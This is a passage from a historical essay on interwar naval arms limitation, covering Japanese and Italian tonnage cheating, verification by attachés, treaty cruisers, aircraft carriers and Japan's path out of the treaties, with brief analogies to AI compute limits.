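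Over the period, engine power for a given tonnage grew by about 6 per cent a year and the weight of a salvo by less than 2 per cent. The comparison slightly overstates the later ship's improvement, because nearly all the battleships designed to treaty limits and finished in wartime were overweight. Even so, the limit on size clearly did not stop ships from improving.

### Disputed readings of the rules

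Sometimes a navy exceeded a limit in the treaty and claimed that another clause allowed it. The best-known case is the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the navy converted from unfinished battlecruisers. Article IX limited such conversions to 33,000 tons, but the Americans could not make effective carriers of them at that weight, and the finished ships weighed about 36,000 tons.

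The Americans relied on the rule that let a navy add 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. They had a case because the rule mentions aircraft carriers as well as capital ships, and the two hulls already existed when the treaty was signed. But the rule is about rebuilding ships that a navy has kept, and these had never been finished. Article IX also set a separate limit for exactly this kind of conversion. The stricter reading is therefore more natural, but the treaty provided no court to rule on it. The navy kept listing the ships at 33,000 tons each, with a note about the allowance. The two ships' extra 6,000 tons came to about 4 per cent of the American total for carriers.

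The powers also argued over the guns of old battleships. Navies wanted to alter the mountings so that the guns could point higher, which could add miles to their range and almost nothing to the ship's tonnage. The treaty barred changes to the "general type of mounting", but it was unclear whether that covered the angle. Accounts differ on who took the stricter view. Naval Gazing says that the Americans at first thought the change illegal but later adopted the British view that it was not. Braisted, however, describes an acrimonious dispute with Britain over an American plan to make the change.

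The definition of standard displacement also left some room for argument. It included all the ammunition a ship was intended to carry in war, but the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition space in a class of cruisers as "emergency reserves", which one reader of *Naval Gazing* counts as a dodge. The blog itself mentions another dodge, which was to leave the liquid out of a ship's torpedo-protection compartments in peacetime so that it did not count.

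### False declarations

Japan and Italy also declared tonnages that were simply untrue. The table gives approximate figures for five classes of ship.

| Class | Declared | Actual standard displacement | Excess | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* (Japan, cruisers) | 10,000 tons | 11,250 to 11,600 tons | 12 to 16% | partly planned, mostly poor weight control |
| *Takao* (Japan, cruisers) | 9,850 tons | 11,350 tons | 15% | probably both |
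| *Mogami* (Japan, cruisers) | 8,500 tons | 11,000 tons | 29% | partly planned, mostly poor weight control |
| *Zara* (Italy, cruisers) | 10,000 tons | 11,700 tons | 17% | planned |
| *Littorio* (Italy, battleships) | 35,000 tons | 40,600 tons | 16% | probably planned |

The *Myōkō* class is the most instructive because its excess can be divided into parts. The military-history blog Weapons and Warfare traces the design, which began within the limit. The navy approved it in August 1923 at 10,000 tons standard, or 11,850 metric tons in the condition the Japanese used for trials, with two-thirds of the ship's supplies on board. The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, had left out torpedoes because he thought they would endanger the ship. After he moved on, the Naval General Staff put them back and added anti-aircraft guns and living quarters. The staff calculated all this would add 500 metric tons, so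 it knew the ships would break the limit.

When *Nachi*, the first of her class to be finished, ran her trials, she weighed 13,338 metric tons, about 1,500 more than the approved design. The General Staff had planned only a third of the excess, and the rest was a mistake. The ship floated lower than intended, leaving only six feet of her armour belt above the water amidships, and the extra weight cut her range by about 1,000 nautical miles.

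Yards laid down the first ships of the *Takao* class in 1927, before *Nachi*'s trials had revealed the error, so the designers may have repeated it. But by the time *Takao* entered service in 1932, the navy must have known from her trials what she weighed, so any false figure it gave out after that was deliberate.

The *Mogami* class came after the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which set separate tonnage totals for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and for those with smaller guns. Japan built four ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and declared them at 8,500 tons, although the design weight was 9,500. To save weight, the builders welded the hulls instead of riveting them and made the upper works of aluminium, but the ships still came out at about 11,000 tons. They were top-heavy, and the welds cracked when the guns fired on trials. The navy had to widen the hulls, which slowed the ships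 by about two knots.

The designers had also planned for a change of guns. From 1939, after Japan had left the treaties, the navy replaced the fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns, raising the weight of a full salvo from roughly 840 kilograms to 1,260. The change broke no treaty still binding on Japan, but it gave the navy four more heavy cruisers without any new hulls. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for this kind of rapid build-up by a party that has left an agreement.

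Italy knowingly built its *Zara*-class cruisers over the treaty limit. An early version with a 200-millimetre armour belt would have been almost 4,000 tons over. The designers reduced the belt to 150 millimetres, lowered part of the hull and left out the torpedo tubes, but the ships were still some 1,500 tons too heavy. Italy declared them at 10,000 tons anyway. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives that ship's displacement as 11,683 tons.

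A London press report of October 1934, *Sea Terror*, announced that the first two *Littorio*-class battleships would weigh 35,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns. They were built with 15-inch guns and weighed over 40,000 tons. Italy probably intended most of the excess, since the ships combined a speed of 30 knots with heavy armour and nine large guns, more than other navies could fit into 35,000 tons. Italy started building them while the treaty limit was in force, though they entered service in 1940, after it had expired.

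Japan's giant battleship *Yamato* did not violate the treaty, though people often cite her as the worst violation. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, points out that Japan began the design in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and did not lay the keel until 1937, when the limits no longer applied.

### Checking without inspectors

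The treaty gave no power the right to inspect another's ships or shipyards, whereas several proposals for limiting AI would send inspectors into data centres. The treaty relied mainly on powers reporting their own construction. When a power replaced a capital ship or an aircraft carrier, it had to tell the others promptly when its government approved the new ship and when work on the keel began. It also had to give the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught when construction began and again when it finished. A power also had to report any warship built in its yards for a country outside the treaty.

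These notices did not cover cruisers, the ships on which Japan cheated most, until the London treaty of 1930 extended them to smaller warships.

Scrapping was easier to check, because anyone who saw the ship afterwards could tell whether the navy had done the work. The navy had six months to make a condemned ship useless for war, which meant removing its guns, ammunition and radio, among other things, and either its side armour or its engines. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

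For everything else, governments depended on published figures, photographs and their naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies. Attachés were America's most important source of information about Japan's forces, but their hosts decided what they saw. Among British officers, Japan let only the attaché or his senior assistant examine ships and technical matters. In May 1936, the British Admiralty proposed the same rule for Japanese officers in Britain.

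An observer on a quay could estimate a ship's length and beam but not its tonnage, because the draught changed with the load. The hull of a *Myōkō*-class cruiser was about 650 feet long and 62 feet wide, and at the waterline it filled perhaps 70 per cent of that rectangle. It would sit an inch lower for about every 67 tons added, so an excess of 1,250 tons would lower it by only about a foot and a half. A full load of fuel, around 2,400 tons, would lower it by three feet. An overweight cruiser with empty tanks therefore looked much like a legal one with half-full tanks.

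*Naval Gazing* estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by giving false draughts, and that anything more would become increasingly obvious. The *Mogami* class exceeded its declared tonnage by almost exactly that much, and the British noticed. When naval intelligence showed the declared figure to the Royal Navy's head of ship design in 1935, he said that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". He could tell without measuring anything because he knew what fifteen guns and engines for 37 knots ought to weigh.

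Other false figures lasted much longer. The US Navy's wartime recognition sheets for its own crews, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class* and *Atago Class* (1942), still listed the *Myōkō* and *Takao* classes at 10,000 and 9,850 tons. They also listed 21-inch torpedo tubes on ships that carried 24-inch torpedoes.

British intelligence had similar strengths and weaknesses. In August 1941 it gave the prime minister an assessment of the Japanese fleet that had most of the numbers right, according to Weapons and Warfare, though it overcounted destroyers (126 when Japan had 112) and submarines (80 when Japan had 65). The assessment also contained important mistakes about the ships' size and weapons.

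### How much did the cheating matter?

The cheating did not affect the ratio in battleships, which the treaty's negotiators cared about most. Japan completed no new battleship while the limits lasted. Its three overweight cruiser classes had twelve ships and about 21,000 tons of undeclared displacement in total, equal to two cruisers of the maximum size. Britain hid slightly more than that, legally, by using legend tons. The United States chose to leave more than twice as much unused. Hoffman notes that in 1936 it was more than 50,000 tons below its limit for aircraft carriers.

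Hoffman also argues that the false figures did not increase the number of ships Japan could have. This is true of the *Myōkō* and *Takao* classes, because the 1922 treaty set no total for cruisers, but it is doubtful for the *Mogami* class. The 1930 treaty did set totals, and Japan declared the four *Mogami*-class ships at a combined 34,000 tons, which would have covered only three of them at their real weight.

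He argues more broadly that the violations had no visible effect on the war. He attributes Japan's early victories in surface battles around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, none of which depended on the size of the ships. This is mostly convincing, but the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942 is a partial exception. *Nachi* and her sister *Haguro* sank two Dutch cruisers there with torpedoes, killing the Allied commander. Torpedoes were among the additions that had first taken the class over the limit. The Japanese navy had since replaced the original tubes, and it could have fitted torpedoes to a cruiser of legal weight by leaving out a gun turret, but exceeding the limit allowed it to have both.

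## Where did naval competition go once battleships were capped?

Most of the false figures that Japan and Italy gave were for cruisers, because these were the largest warships they could still build in unlimited numbers. By the end of 1926, all five navies were building cruisers at or near the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Naval officers called these ships treaty cruisers.

### The 10,000-ton line

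Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and raided or protected merchant shipping. According to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), they normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American cruisers had usually carried 6-inch guns before the war. The exception was Britain's *Hawkins* class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Britain had designed these ships during the war to make long searches for German raiders.

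American officers posted to London saw the *Hawkins* design and liked it. In 1920 an admiral gave the US Navy's General Board a plan for ten "scout cruisers" of 10,000 tons. Hughes followed the board's advice when he proposed a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns in December 1921. The limits also allowed the ships that Britain had just built.

Accounts differ on why the conference set no limit on total cruiser and destroyer tonnage. Fanning attributes this to France's insistence on 90,000 tons of submarines, after which Britain refused to limit the ships it would need to fight them. Naval Gazing (2018) puts more weight on Britain's belief that it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. Either reason would have been enough for Britain to refuse a limit.

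The maximum size allowed for cruisers quickly became the standard. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns had to expect to meet a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns. *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), a critical article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, said the navy wanted such ships "because they are the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. A cap on training compute could have the same effect if each developer assumed that its rivals would train up to the cap.

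The table counts the cruisers with 8-inch guns that each navy began between 1922 and 1930.

| Navy | Number | First one begun | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | 1924 | thirteen County class, *York*, *Exeter* |
| Japan | 12 | 1922 | two *Furutaka*, two *Aoba*, four *Myōkō*, four *Takao* |
| United States | 11 | 1926 | two *Pensacola*, six *Northampton*, two *Portland*, one *New Orleans* |
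| France | 6 | 1924 | two *Duquesne*, four *Suffren* |
| Italy | 6 | 1925 | two *Trento*, three *Zara*, *Bolzano* |

Only six of these fifty ships were designed to be much smaller than the limit. Japan declared the ships of the *Furutaka* and *Aoba* classes at 7,100 tons each. They carried six guns apiece, and the *Furutaka* design predated the treaty. Britain designed *York* and *Exeter* at a little over 8,000 tons to save money.

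The Americans started last because Congress at first provided no money for the eight cruisers it approved in 1924. By 1927, according to Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000.

### What designers gave up

The General Board wanted a 10,000-ton ship that could steam 10,000 miles, reach 35 knots and carry 8-inch guns, which left little weight for armour. In 1921 the board asked for little protection beyond a splinter-proof bridge and an armour belt for the machinery, and it argued that heavier guns would compensate.

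The *Pensacola* class had ten 8-inch guns, a speed of 32.5 knots, and armour at most 4 inches thick on the sides and 1.75 inches on the deck. *More With Less* (2024), a student essay from StMU Research Scholars, quotes Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the navy's head of ordnance, on the case against thicker side armour. He explained that another inch would add only 1,500 to 2,000 yards to the ranges at which it kept out 8-inch shells, and he recommended only enough armour to stop destroyers' 5-inch and 6-inch shells. A treaty cruiser could therefore severely damage another but could not withstand the same fire itself.

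Other navies made similar choices. Italy's *Trento* class gave up protection for speed, and Britain's County class had long range but very thin armour. British officers were uneasy about the thin armour. Lord Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, wrote after the war that poor protection had denied the navy victories. By late 1926, British designers were giving armour priority over guns.

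The 8-inch gun may not have been the better weapon. Its 250-pound shell needed loading machinery, while sailors could load a 100-pound 6-inch shell by hand. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a cruiser with 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as one with the same number of 8-inch guns. For every 250 pounds of shell from an 8-inch gun, a 6-inch gun would therefore fire 200 to 300 pounds. The 8-inch gun had the advantage at long range and against armour. Fanning suspects that the General Board chose it partly because it was bigger.

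Another criticism in the article was that the treaty cruiser did no job well. It was no better a scout than a smaller ship, too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers, and too weak to survive near battleships. Its best use was hunting other cruisers on the trade routes.

Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who thought the treaty had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. This is probably right for Europe, where France and Italy were building light cruisers with 6-inch guns before the conference. It is doubtful for the United States, where the General Board wanted 10,000-ton ships before the treaty and its engineers had also drawn one of 12,000 tons. Without a limit, American and Japanese cruisers might have kept growing, as battleships had.

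### Destroyers, submarines and aircraft

Japan especially valued the smaller classes of warship because they could wear down the American battle fleet on its way across the Pacific. Its planners wanted fast long-range submarines, destroyers that could attack with torpedoes at night, and aircraft carriers.

From 1926 Japan built the *Fubuki* class, destroyers of about 1,700 tons with six 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes. The typical American destroyer, left over from the war, displaced about 1,200 tons and had four 4-inch guns. France built destroyers of well over 2,000 tons, some of which could exceed 40 knots. Its submarine *Surcouf* displaced 2,880 tons on the surface and carried two 8-inch guns, the largest calibre the treaty allowed on a cruiser.

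The treaty did not limit aircraft either, whether at sea or ashore. In the 1930s the Japanese navy developed long-range bombers that could attack an approaching fleet from island airfields. In December 1941 its land-based bombers sank two British capital ships, *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, off Malaya.

The 1922 treaty also did not limit how many small aircraft carriers a navy could build. It defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards a navy's carrier total. Japan's two big carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had already used 53,800 tons of its 81,000-ton allowance. In November 1929 Japan began building *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons with room for 24 aircraft, which would not count against the remaining 27,200 tons.

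Five months later the powers changed the definition to cover carriers of any size. *Ryūjō* now counted toward Japan's carrier limit regardless of its weight, so the Japanese added a second hangar to double the number of aircraft it could carry. The hull was too light for the second hangar, so the ship was top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it twice by 1936. Japan built no more carriers to this design.

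### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to close the largest of these gaps. It lasted from 20 June to 4 August 1927, according to Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*. France and Italy declined to take part, so only the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated.

Just before the conference opened, a cable in Papers Past's *American Proposals* reported that the Americans wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to smaller warships and keep the 10,000-ton maximum for a cruiser. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) puts the proposed American and British limit at around 250,000 tons of cruisers each, which fit the number the US Navy planned to buy. Britain wanted 70 cruisers and proposed dividing them into heavy ones, which would be the existing treaty cruisers, and light ones of at most 7,500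 tons with 6-inch guns.

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two sides were.

| Average size of a cruiser | Ships within 250,000 tons | Tonnage needed for 70 ships |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tons | 25 | 700,000 tons |
| 7,500 tons | 33 | 525,000 tons |
| 6,000 tons | 41 | 420,000 tons |

Even if every British cruiser displaced only 6,000 tons, Britain could not have got 70 of them into the American total.

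The disagreement came from geography. Britain needed many cruisers because it had to protect merchant ships on many routes at once. It also had fuelling stations along most of those routes, so its cruisers didn't need large fuel tanks. The Spectator's *Naval Limitation*, a British comment from that June, added that the navy had to watch the growing fleets of destroyers and submarines in Europe, which had no parallel near American waters.

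The United States had few bases and a wide ocean to cross. According to an estimate in the 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, Britain could use 6,500-ton cruisers efficiently, but the United States needed ships of 9,000 tons or more solely because it had few places to refuel. If a ship had to be that large, American officers saw no reason to give it small guns.

The Americans also had reason to distrust the British proposal to limit guns to 6 inches, because the limit would have applied equally to everyone but helped Britain most. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet, and in wartime it could arm liners with 6-inch guns and use them as extra cruisers. These would have been of some use against a light cruiser but hardly any against a ship with 8-inch guns.

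Each government thought the other was trying to gain an advantage. A British minister told the House of Lords in July that there was no basis for suspecting that Britain wanted to end naval equality with the United States (Hansard (1927)). In the first weeks of the talks, the Americans refused to give up the 10,000-ton ship or to grant Britain a larger cruiser tonnage, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927). Britain was willing to let the United States build as many cruisers as Britain did. The Americans saw little value in this, because they would have had to buy twice as many cruisers as they wanted or accept second place.

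Japan's delegates cared more about the ratio. They wanted the 70 per cent they had not got at Washington, and they tried but failed to reach a compromise with the British.

Three shipbuilding companies paid an American lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 Geneva Naval Conference, where he spent the summer feeding reporters hostile stories about Britain. He later claimed credit for the conference's failure, but the American and British governments had been hundreds of thousands of tons apart on cruiser limits before he arrived.

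The battleship ratio had been easier to agree on because all three navies wanted battleships for the same purpose, to fight other battleships. Cruisers did several jobs, and each country needed a different mix of cruisers. One tonnage total for the whole class would always suit one navy better than another. The countries could instead split the class and let each have more of the kind it wanted, but they had not yet agreed how many tons of one kind were worth a ton of the other.

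Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, writes that Anglo-American relations reached their lowest point after the conference and the failure of a separate Anglo-French compromise. Early in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers beyond the eight of 1924.

### What London closed

The powers met again in London in January 1930. By then the Depression had begun, and Britain's new Labour government had cut its requirement from 70 cruisers to 50. The treaty they signed on 22 April followed the British idea of dividing cruisers into heavy and light, and limited light cruisers to guns no larger than 6.1 inches. The table gives the totals for the end of 1936 from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and Japan's share calculated from them.

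| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons (18 ships) | 146,800 tons (15 ships) | 108,400 tons (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |
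| All four | 526,200 tons | 541,700 tons | 367,050 tons | 70% |

The negotiators solved the Geneva problem by giving the United States a choice. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it gave up all three, it would have fifteen heavy cruisers, the same number as Britain, and 338,998 tons of cruisers in total, compared with Britain's 339,000. The Americans could therefore match the British cruiser fleet, or have three more heavy cruisers and about 15,500 fewer tons overall. The treaty set how much light-cruiser tonnage could replace a heavy cruiser without anyone having to prove what a heavy cruiser was worth in battle.

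The 1930 London Naval Treaty gave Japan the 70 per cent ratio it wanted overall, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships its navy cared about most. To soften this, the United States agreed not to finish its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936 or its eighteenth before 1938, so for most of the treaty's life Japan would have twelve to the Americans' fifteen. Even so, the treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo.

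The 1930 London Naval Treaty also closed several smaller gaps. It limited destroyers to 1,850 tons and 5.1-inch guns, and ships over 1,500 tons could make up only 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. New submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons, except for three larger ones per country, and France could keep its submarine *Surcouf*. The five powers extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build the ships that the 1922 treaty had allowed them in the 1920s. The three largest navies also disposed of nine old capital ships between them.

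### What stayed open

France and Italy did not accept the class totals. Britain in particular worried about what they might build, so the treaty included an escalator clause. If one of the three powers thought an outsider's new ships threatened its security, it could raise its total after notifying the other two. They could then raise theirs in proportion.

Each new limit also gave designers another size to build up to. A light cruiser had to have small guns but could still weigh 10,000 tons, and within a few years of the treaty some were as large as heavy cruisers. The United States answered Japan's *Mogami* class with the *Brooklyn* class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

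Warships of up to 600 tons were exempt from the totals. Japan used this exemption to build a class of small torpedo boats with nearly the armament of a destroyer. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about a hundred men.

Ships not built for fighting were also exempt, provided they were slow and lightly armed. In the 1930s Japan built three submarine-support ships so that it could later convert them into aircraft carriers, and it converted them between 1940 and 1942.

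The negotiators deliberately left one large gap. A navy could fit landing decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without those ships counting as aircraft carriers. For the United States this came to almost 81,000 tons, equal to 60 per cent of its carrier allowance. American designers considered a ship with eight 6-inch guns and a flight deck, which the U.S. Naval Institute article described as the best all-round cruiser anyone had conceived. The navy never built one. The loophole was of little use because Congress would not pay even for the ordinary carriers that the treaties already allowed.

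### Did the treaty hasten the aircraft carrier?

Aircraft carriers decided most of the major naval battles of the Pacific war, and some of the most important carriers existed because of the 1922 treaty. The United States had six battlecruisers under construction when the conference met. The treaty required it to scrap four but let it convert two, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into carriers. Japan had the same right and chose *Akagi* and *Amagi*. An earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in 1923, so Japan converted the unfinished battleship *Kaga* instead. *Akagi* and *Kaga* were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

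Without the treaty, both navies would probably have finished these ships with heavy guns, if they had found the money to finish them. The only American carrier in 1922 was *Langley*, a converted coal ship that could make about 15 knots. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* could make 33 knots and carried more than twice as many aircraft. In a 1929 fleet exercise, *Saratoga* launched a successful mock attack on the Panama Canal, which helped convince American officers that carriers could strike on their own.

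The pause in battleship building probably helped carriers too. Hoffman says that the three largest navies spent more on carriers than they otherwise would have, because they could not spend the money on new battleships. The General Board asked for carriers throughout the 1920s but ranked them last on its list, with battleship modernisation first. In 1934, when the limits were expected to end, it went back to asking for more battleships than carriers.

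Some people also credit the ban on new Pacific bases with encouraging aircraft carriers, since a fleet that couldn't rely on stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines would need carriers to launch its planes. The argument is sensible, but it assumes Congress would otherwise have paid for the bases, and Hughes thought it never would have. If he was right, American planners would have faced the same problem without the ban.

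One argument against the treaty's influence is that the British, Japanese and US navies were going to have carriers anyway. Britain completed *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. Japan began the small carrier *Hōshō* in 1920, and the US Navy was already converting *Langley* when the delegates met. What carriers could do depended on their aircraft, which the treaty didn't limit. The torpedo bomber that the US Navy introduced in 1928 had a 525-horsepower engine and a top speed of 114 miles an hour. The Japanese torpedo bombers at Pearl Harbor had 1,000 horsepower and could fly at about 235 miles an hour. Engine makers would have made most of that progress for civil and army aircraft without the treaty.

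The treaty also restricted carriers. After the two conversions, the United States had 69,000 tons of its allowance left on paper, which the General Board wanted to divide into five ships of 13,800 tons. The first, *Ranger*, was too small and slow, and the navy changed its plan. In Britain, according to a study Costlow quotes, the treaty led politicians to expect further cuts, so the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft.

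Britain is the best evidence that the treaty was not enough by itself to develop carrier aviation. It had the same carrier allowance as the United States, had more experience than anyone, and also converted large wartime hulls. Yet by 1929, according to the StMU essay, it had fallen behind the Americans and the Japanese in using carriers. A likely reason is that the Royal Air Force ran Britain's naval aviation for most of the period, while the American and Japanese navies ran their own. France completed only one carrier under its allowance, and Italy completed none.

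The treaty probably gave the American and Japanese navies large, fast carriers several years earlier than they would have had them otherwise. The early start was valuable because officers could practise with big carriers for a decade before aircraft could sink a modern battleship. This was luck, since the negotiators let navies convert capital-ship hulls into carriers mainly so that governments would not have to throw away expensive hulls.

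### How much did the navies save?

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the treaty increased naval spending "all along the line" by creating the treaty cruiser. If that were true, the limits on battleships would have saved no money.

No complete accounts exist of what the navies would have spent without the treaty, but tonnage gives a rough measure of how much American building shifted to cruisers. The United States had fifteen capital ships under construction. It finished two, converted two and gave up the other eleven, which would have totalled about 466,000 tons. By the end of 1930 it had begun eleven treaty cruisers, totalling at most 110,000 tons. Even if every cruiser was built in place of a capital ship, they replaced less than a quarter of the tonnage given up.

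Both figures are uncertain. The General Board had wanted ten such cruisers in 1920, so the treaty did not cause all of that building. But Congress might not have paid for all eleven capital ships, in which case the treaty saved less than it seems.

For Britain the comparison is easier to make in money. It saved about £28 million on capital ships and spent a little over a third of that on making its cruisers larger. The four 48,000-ton battlecruisers it cancelled would have cost some £43 million at *Nelson*'s price per ton, and it spent £15 million on *Nelson* and *Rodney* instead. Its fifteen heavy cruisers cost roughly £30 million, at about £2 million for a County-class ship, or as much as four battleships at *Nelson*'s price of about £7.5 million. But Britain needed new cruisers anyway, and fifteen ships of 6,500 tons at the same cost per ton would have saved only about £10 million, which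 is a fairer estimate of the treaty cruiser's extra cost.

Japan diverted more to other types of warship than the other powers did, building twelve heavy cruisers, the *Fubuki*-class destroyers and many submarines. Yet by the mid-1920s its naval budget was roughly half its 1921 level. The treaty was only part of the reason, because the recession and the cost of rebuilding Tokyo and Yokohama after the earthquake would have forced cuts anyway.

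## Why did Japan leave the naval treaties, and what followed?

The Washington treaty had helped to halve Japan's naval budget by the mid-1920s, but it had also split the navy into what historians call the Treaty faction and the Fleet faction. The Treaty faction agreed with Katō Tomosaburō that Japan could not win a building race and was safer with a limit on American ships. Its officers held most of the senior posts in the navy ministry, which dealt with the cabinet and the budget. The Fleet faction, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff, followed Katō Kanji and wanted 70 per cent of American strength or no treaty at all.

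Tomosaburō became prime minister in 1922 and encouraged officers who supported the treaty. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, nobody had the authority to take his place after he died the next year, and the admirals fought one another behind the scenes under seven short-lived cabinets. The navy's planning had already shifted toward Kanji's views. Costlow quotes Asada's remark that Japan's defence policy adopted the idea that war with the United States was inevitable just when the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other.

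American behaviour sometimes helped Kanji. Before the Geneva conference of 1927, Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that if they refused a 10:10:6 ratio in smaller warships, they would face an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth".

### The quarrel of 1930

By the time of the London conference, Kanji was chief of the Naval General Staff. He ran a publicity campaign for 70 per cent in smaller warships, pressed the cabinet to commit to that figure, and added hardliners to the delegation, including Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

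The compromise that reached Tokyo in March 1930 gave Japan nearly 70 per cent overall but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Kanji said Japan's honour and safety required a clear 70 per cent in cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, replied that a refusal would start an arms race Japan could not win. In London, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, hinted that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi then went to the emperor, Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty. The cabinet approved the terms on 1 April, and members of the Japanese delegation in London came to blows over the decision.

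The argument then turned to the constitution. Article 11 of the 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 gave him the power to fix their organisation and peacetime size. In practice he acted on the advice of the chiefs of the general staffs in matters of command, and of cabinet ministers in affairs of state. Neither article settled whose advice he should take on the size of the fleet.

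Hamaguchi's government relied on an interpretation by Minobe Tatsukichi, a law professor at Tokyo Imperial University. Minobe argued that the size of the fleet was an affair of state, so the cabinet could decide it after hearing the staff's opinion. Kanji's supporters answered that the staff could not take responsibility for defending the country with a fleet it considered too small. In their view, Hamaguchi had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command by accepting the treaty over the staff's objection.

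Minobe had the stronger legal argument, since the constitution dealt with the command of the armed forces and their size in separate articles. He also had a precedent, because Tomosaburō had accepted the 1922 ratio over the objections of his naval experts. But Tomosaburō was an admiral and the navy minister, whereas Hamaguchi was a civilian running the navy ministry while its minister was in London. A court official had also put off Kanji's audience with the emperor until the day after the cabinet's decision. Many officers concluded that civilians had silenced the navy.

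The opposition party took up Kanji's charge in parliament to embarrass the government, although it would need the same powers if it took office. Its leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, became prime minister in December 1931, and young naval officers murdered him five months later.

Hamaguchi won the Privy Council's approval for the treaty in October 1930, with help from the emperor and the last of the elder statesmen who had guided Japan since the nineteenth century. Six weeks later a right-wing nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August. Kanji had resigned in June. To calm the dispute, the navy had adopted a rule that its minister and its chief of staff must agree on the size of the fleet. Although Kanji's side had failed to stop this treaty, the rule settled the constitutional question in its favor by giving the General Staff a veto over any future one.

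### The removal of the Treaty faction

The Fleet faction used the next four years to take control of the navy. In February 1932 Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, who sympathised with the faction, became chief of the General Staff. Ministers found it hard to contradict a member of the imperial family. In October 1933 new regulations reduced the ministry's influence and gave his staff the leading role in deciding how large a fleet Japan needed.

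The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced the leading supporters of the treaties to retire early. Yamanashi Katsunoshin, who as vice-minister had helped Hamaguchi get the London terms accepted, left active service in March 1933. Taniguchi Naomi, Kanji's successor as chief of staff, followed in September. Sakonji Seizō, a naval adviser at the London conference, and Terashima Ken left in March 1934. Hori Teikichi, who had run the ministry's naval affairs bureau in 1930, left in December 1934, two weeks before Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

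The retirements left few senior officers to argue Tomosaburō's case within the navy, and even a sympathetic prime minister could not make up for their absence. Admiral Okada Keisuke had worked in 1930 to persuade the navy to accept the London treaty, but as prime minister in 1934 he presided over the decision to end the Washington treaty.

### The common upper limit

When preliminary talks opened in London in October 1934, Japan no longer asked for 70 per cent. It wanted to replace the ratio with a common upper limit on total tonnage for the largest navies, and to abolish "offensive" ships or cut them severely. Naval Gazing describes the proposal as abolishing all battleships and aircraft carriers and giving Japan full parity in cruisers and smaller craft.

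Japanese diplomats presented the plan as disarmament. Saito Hirosi, the ambassador in Washington, said Japan would discard half its navy if the three powers agreed on a common maximum, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*. According to a report held by Papers Past, a Japanese spokesman later said Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level.

After the London treaty of 1930, the United States and Britain had fifteen capital ships each and Japan had nine. Norman Davis, the American negotiator, told the Senate that Japan's plan for equal fleets would turn the 5:5:3 ratio into either 3:3:3 or 5:5:5 (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). At those fleet sizes, 3:3:3 would require the United States and Britain to scrap six ships each, while 5:5:5 would allow Japan to build six more.

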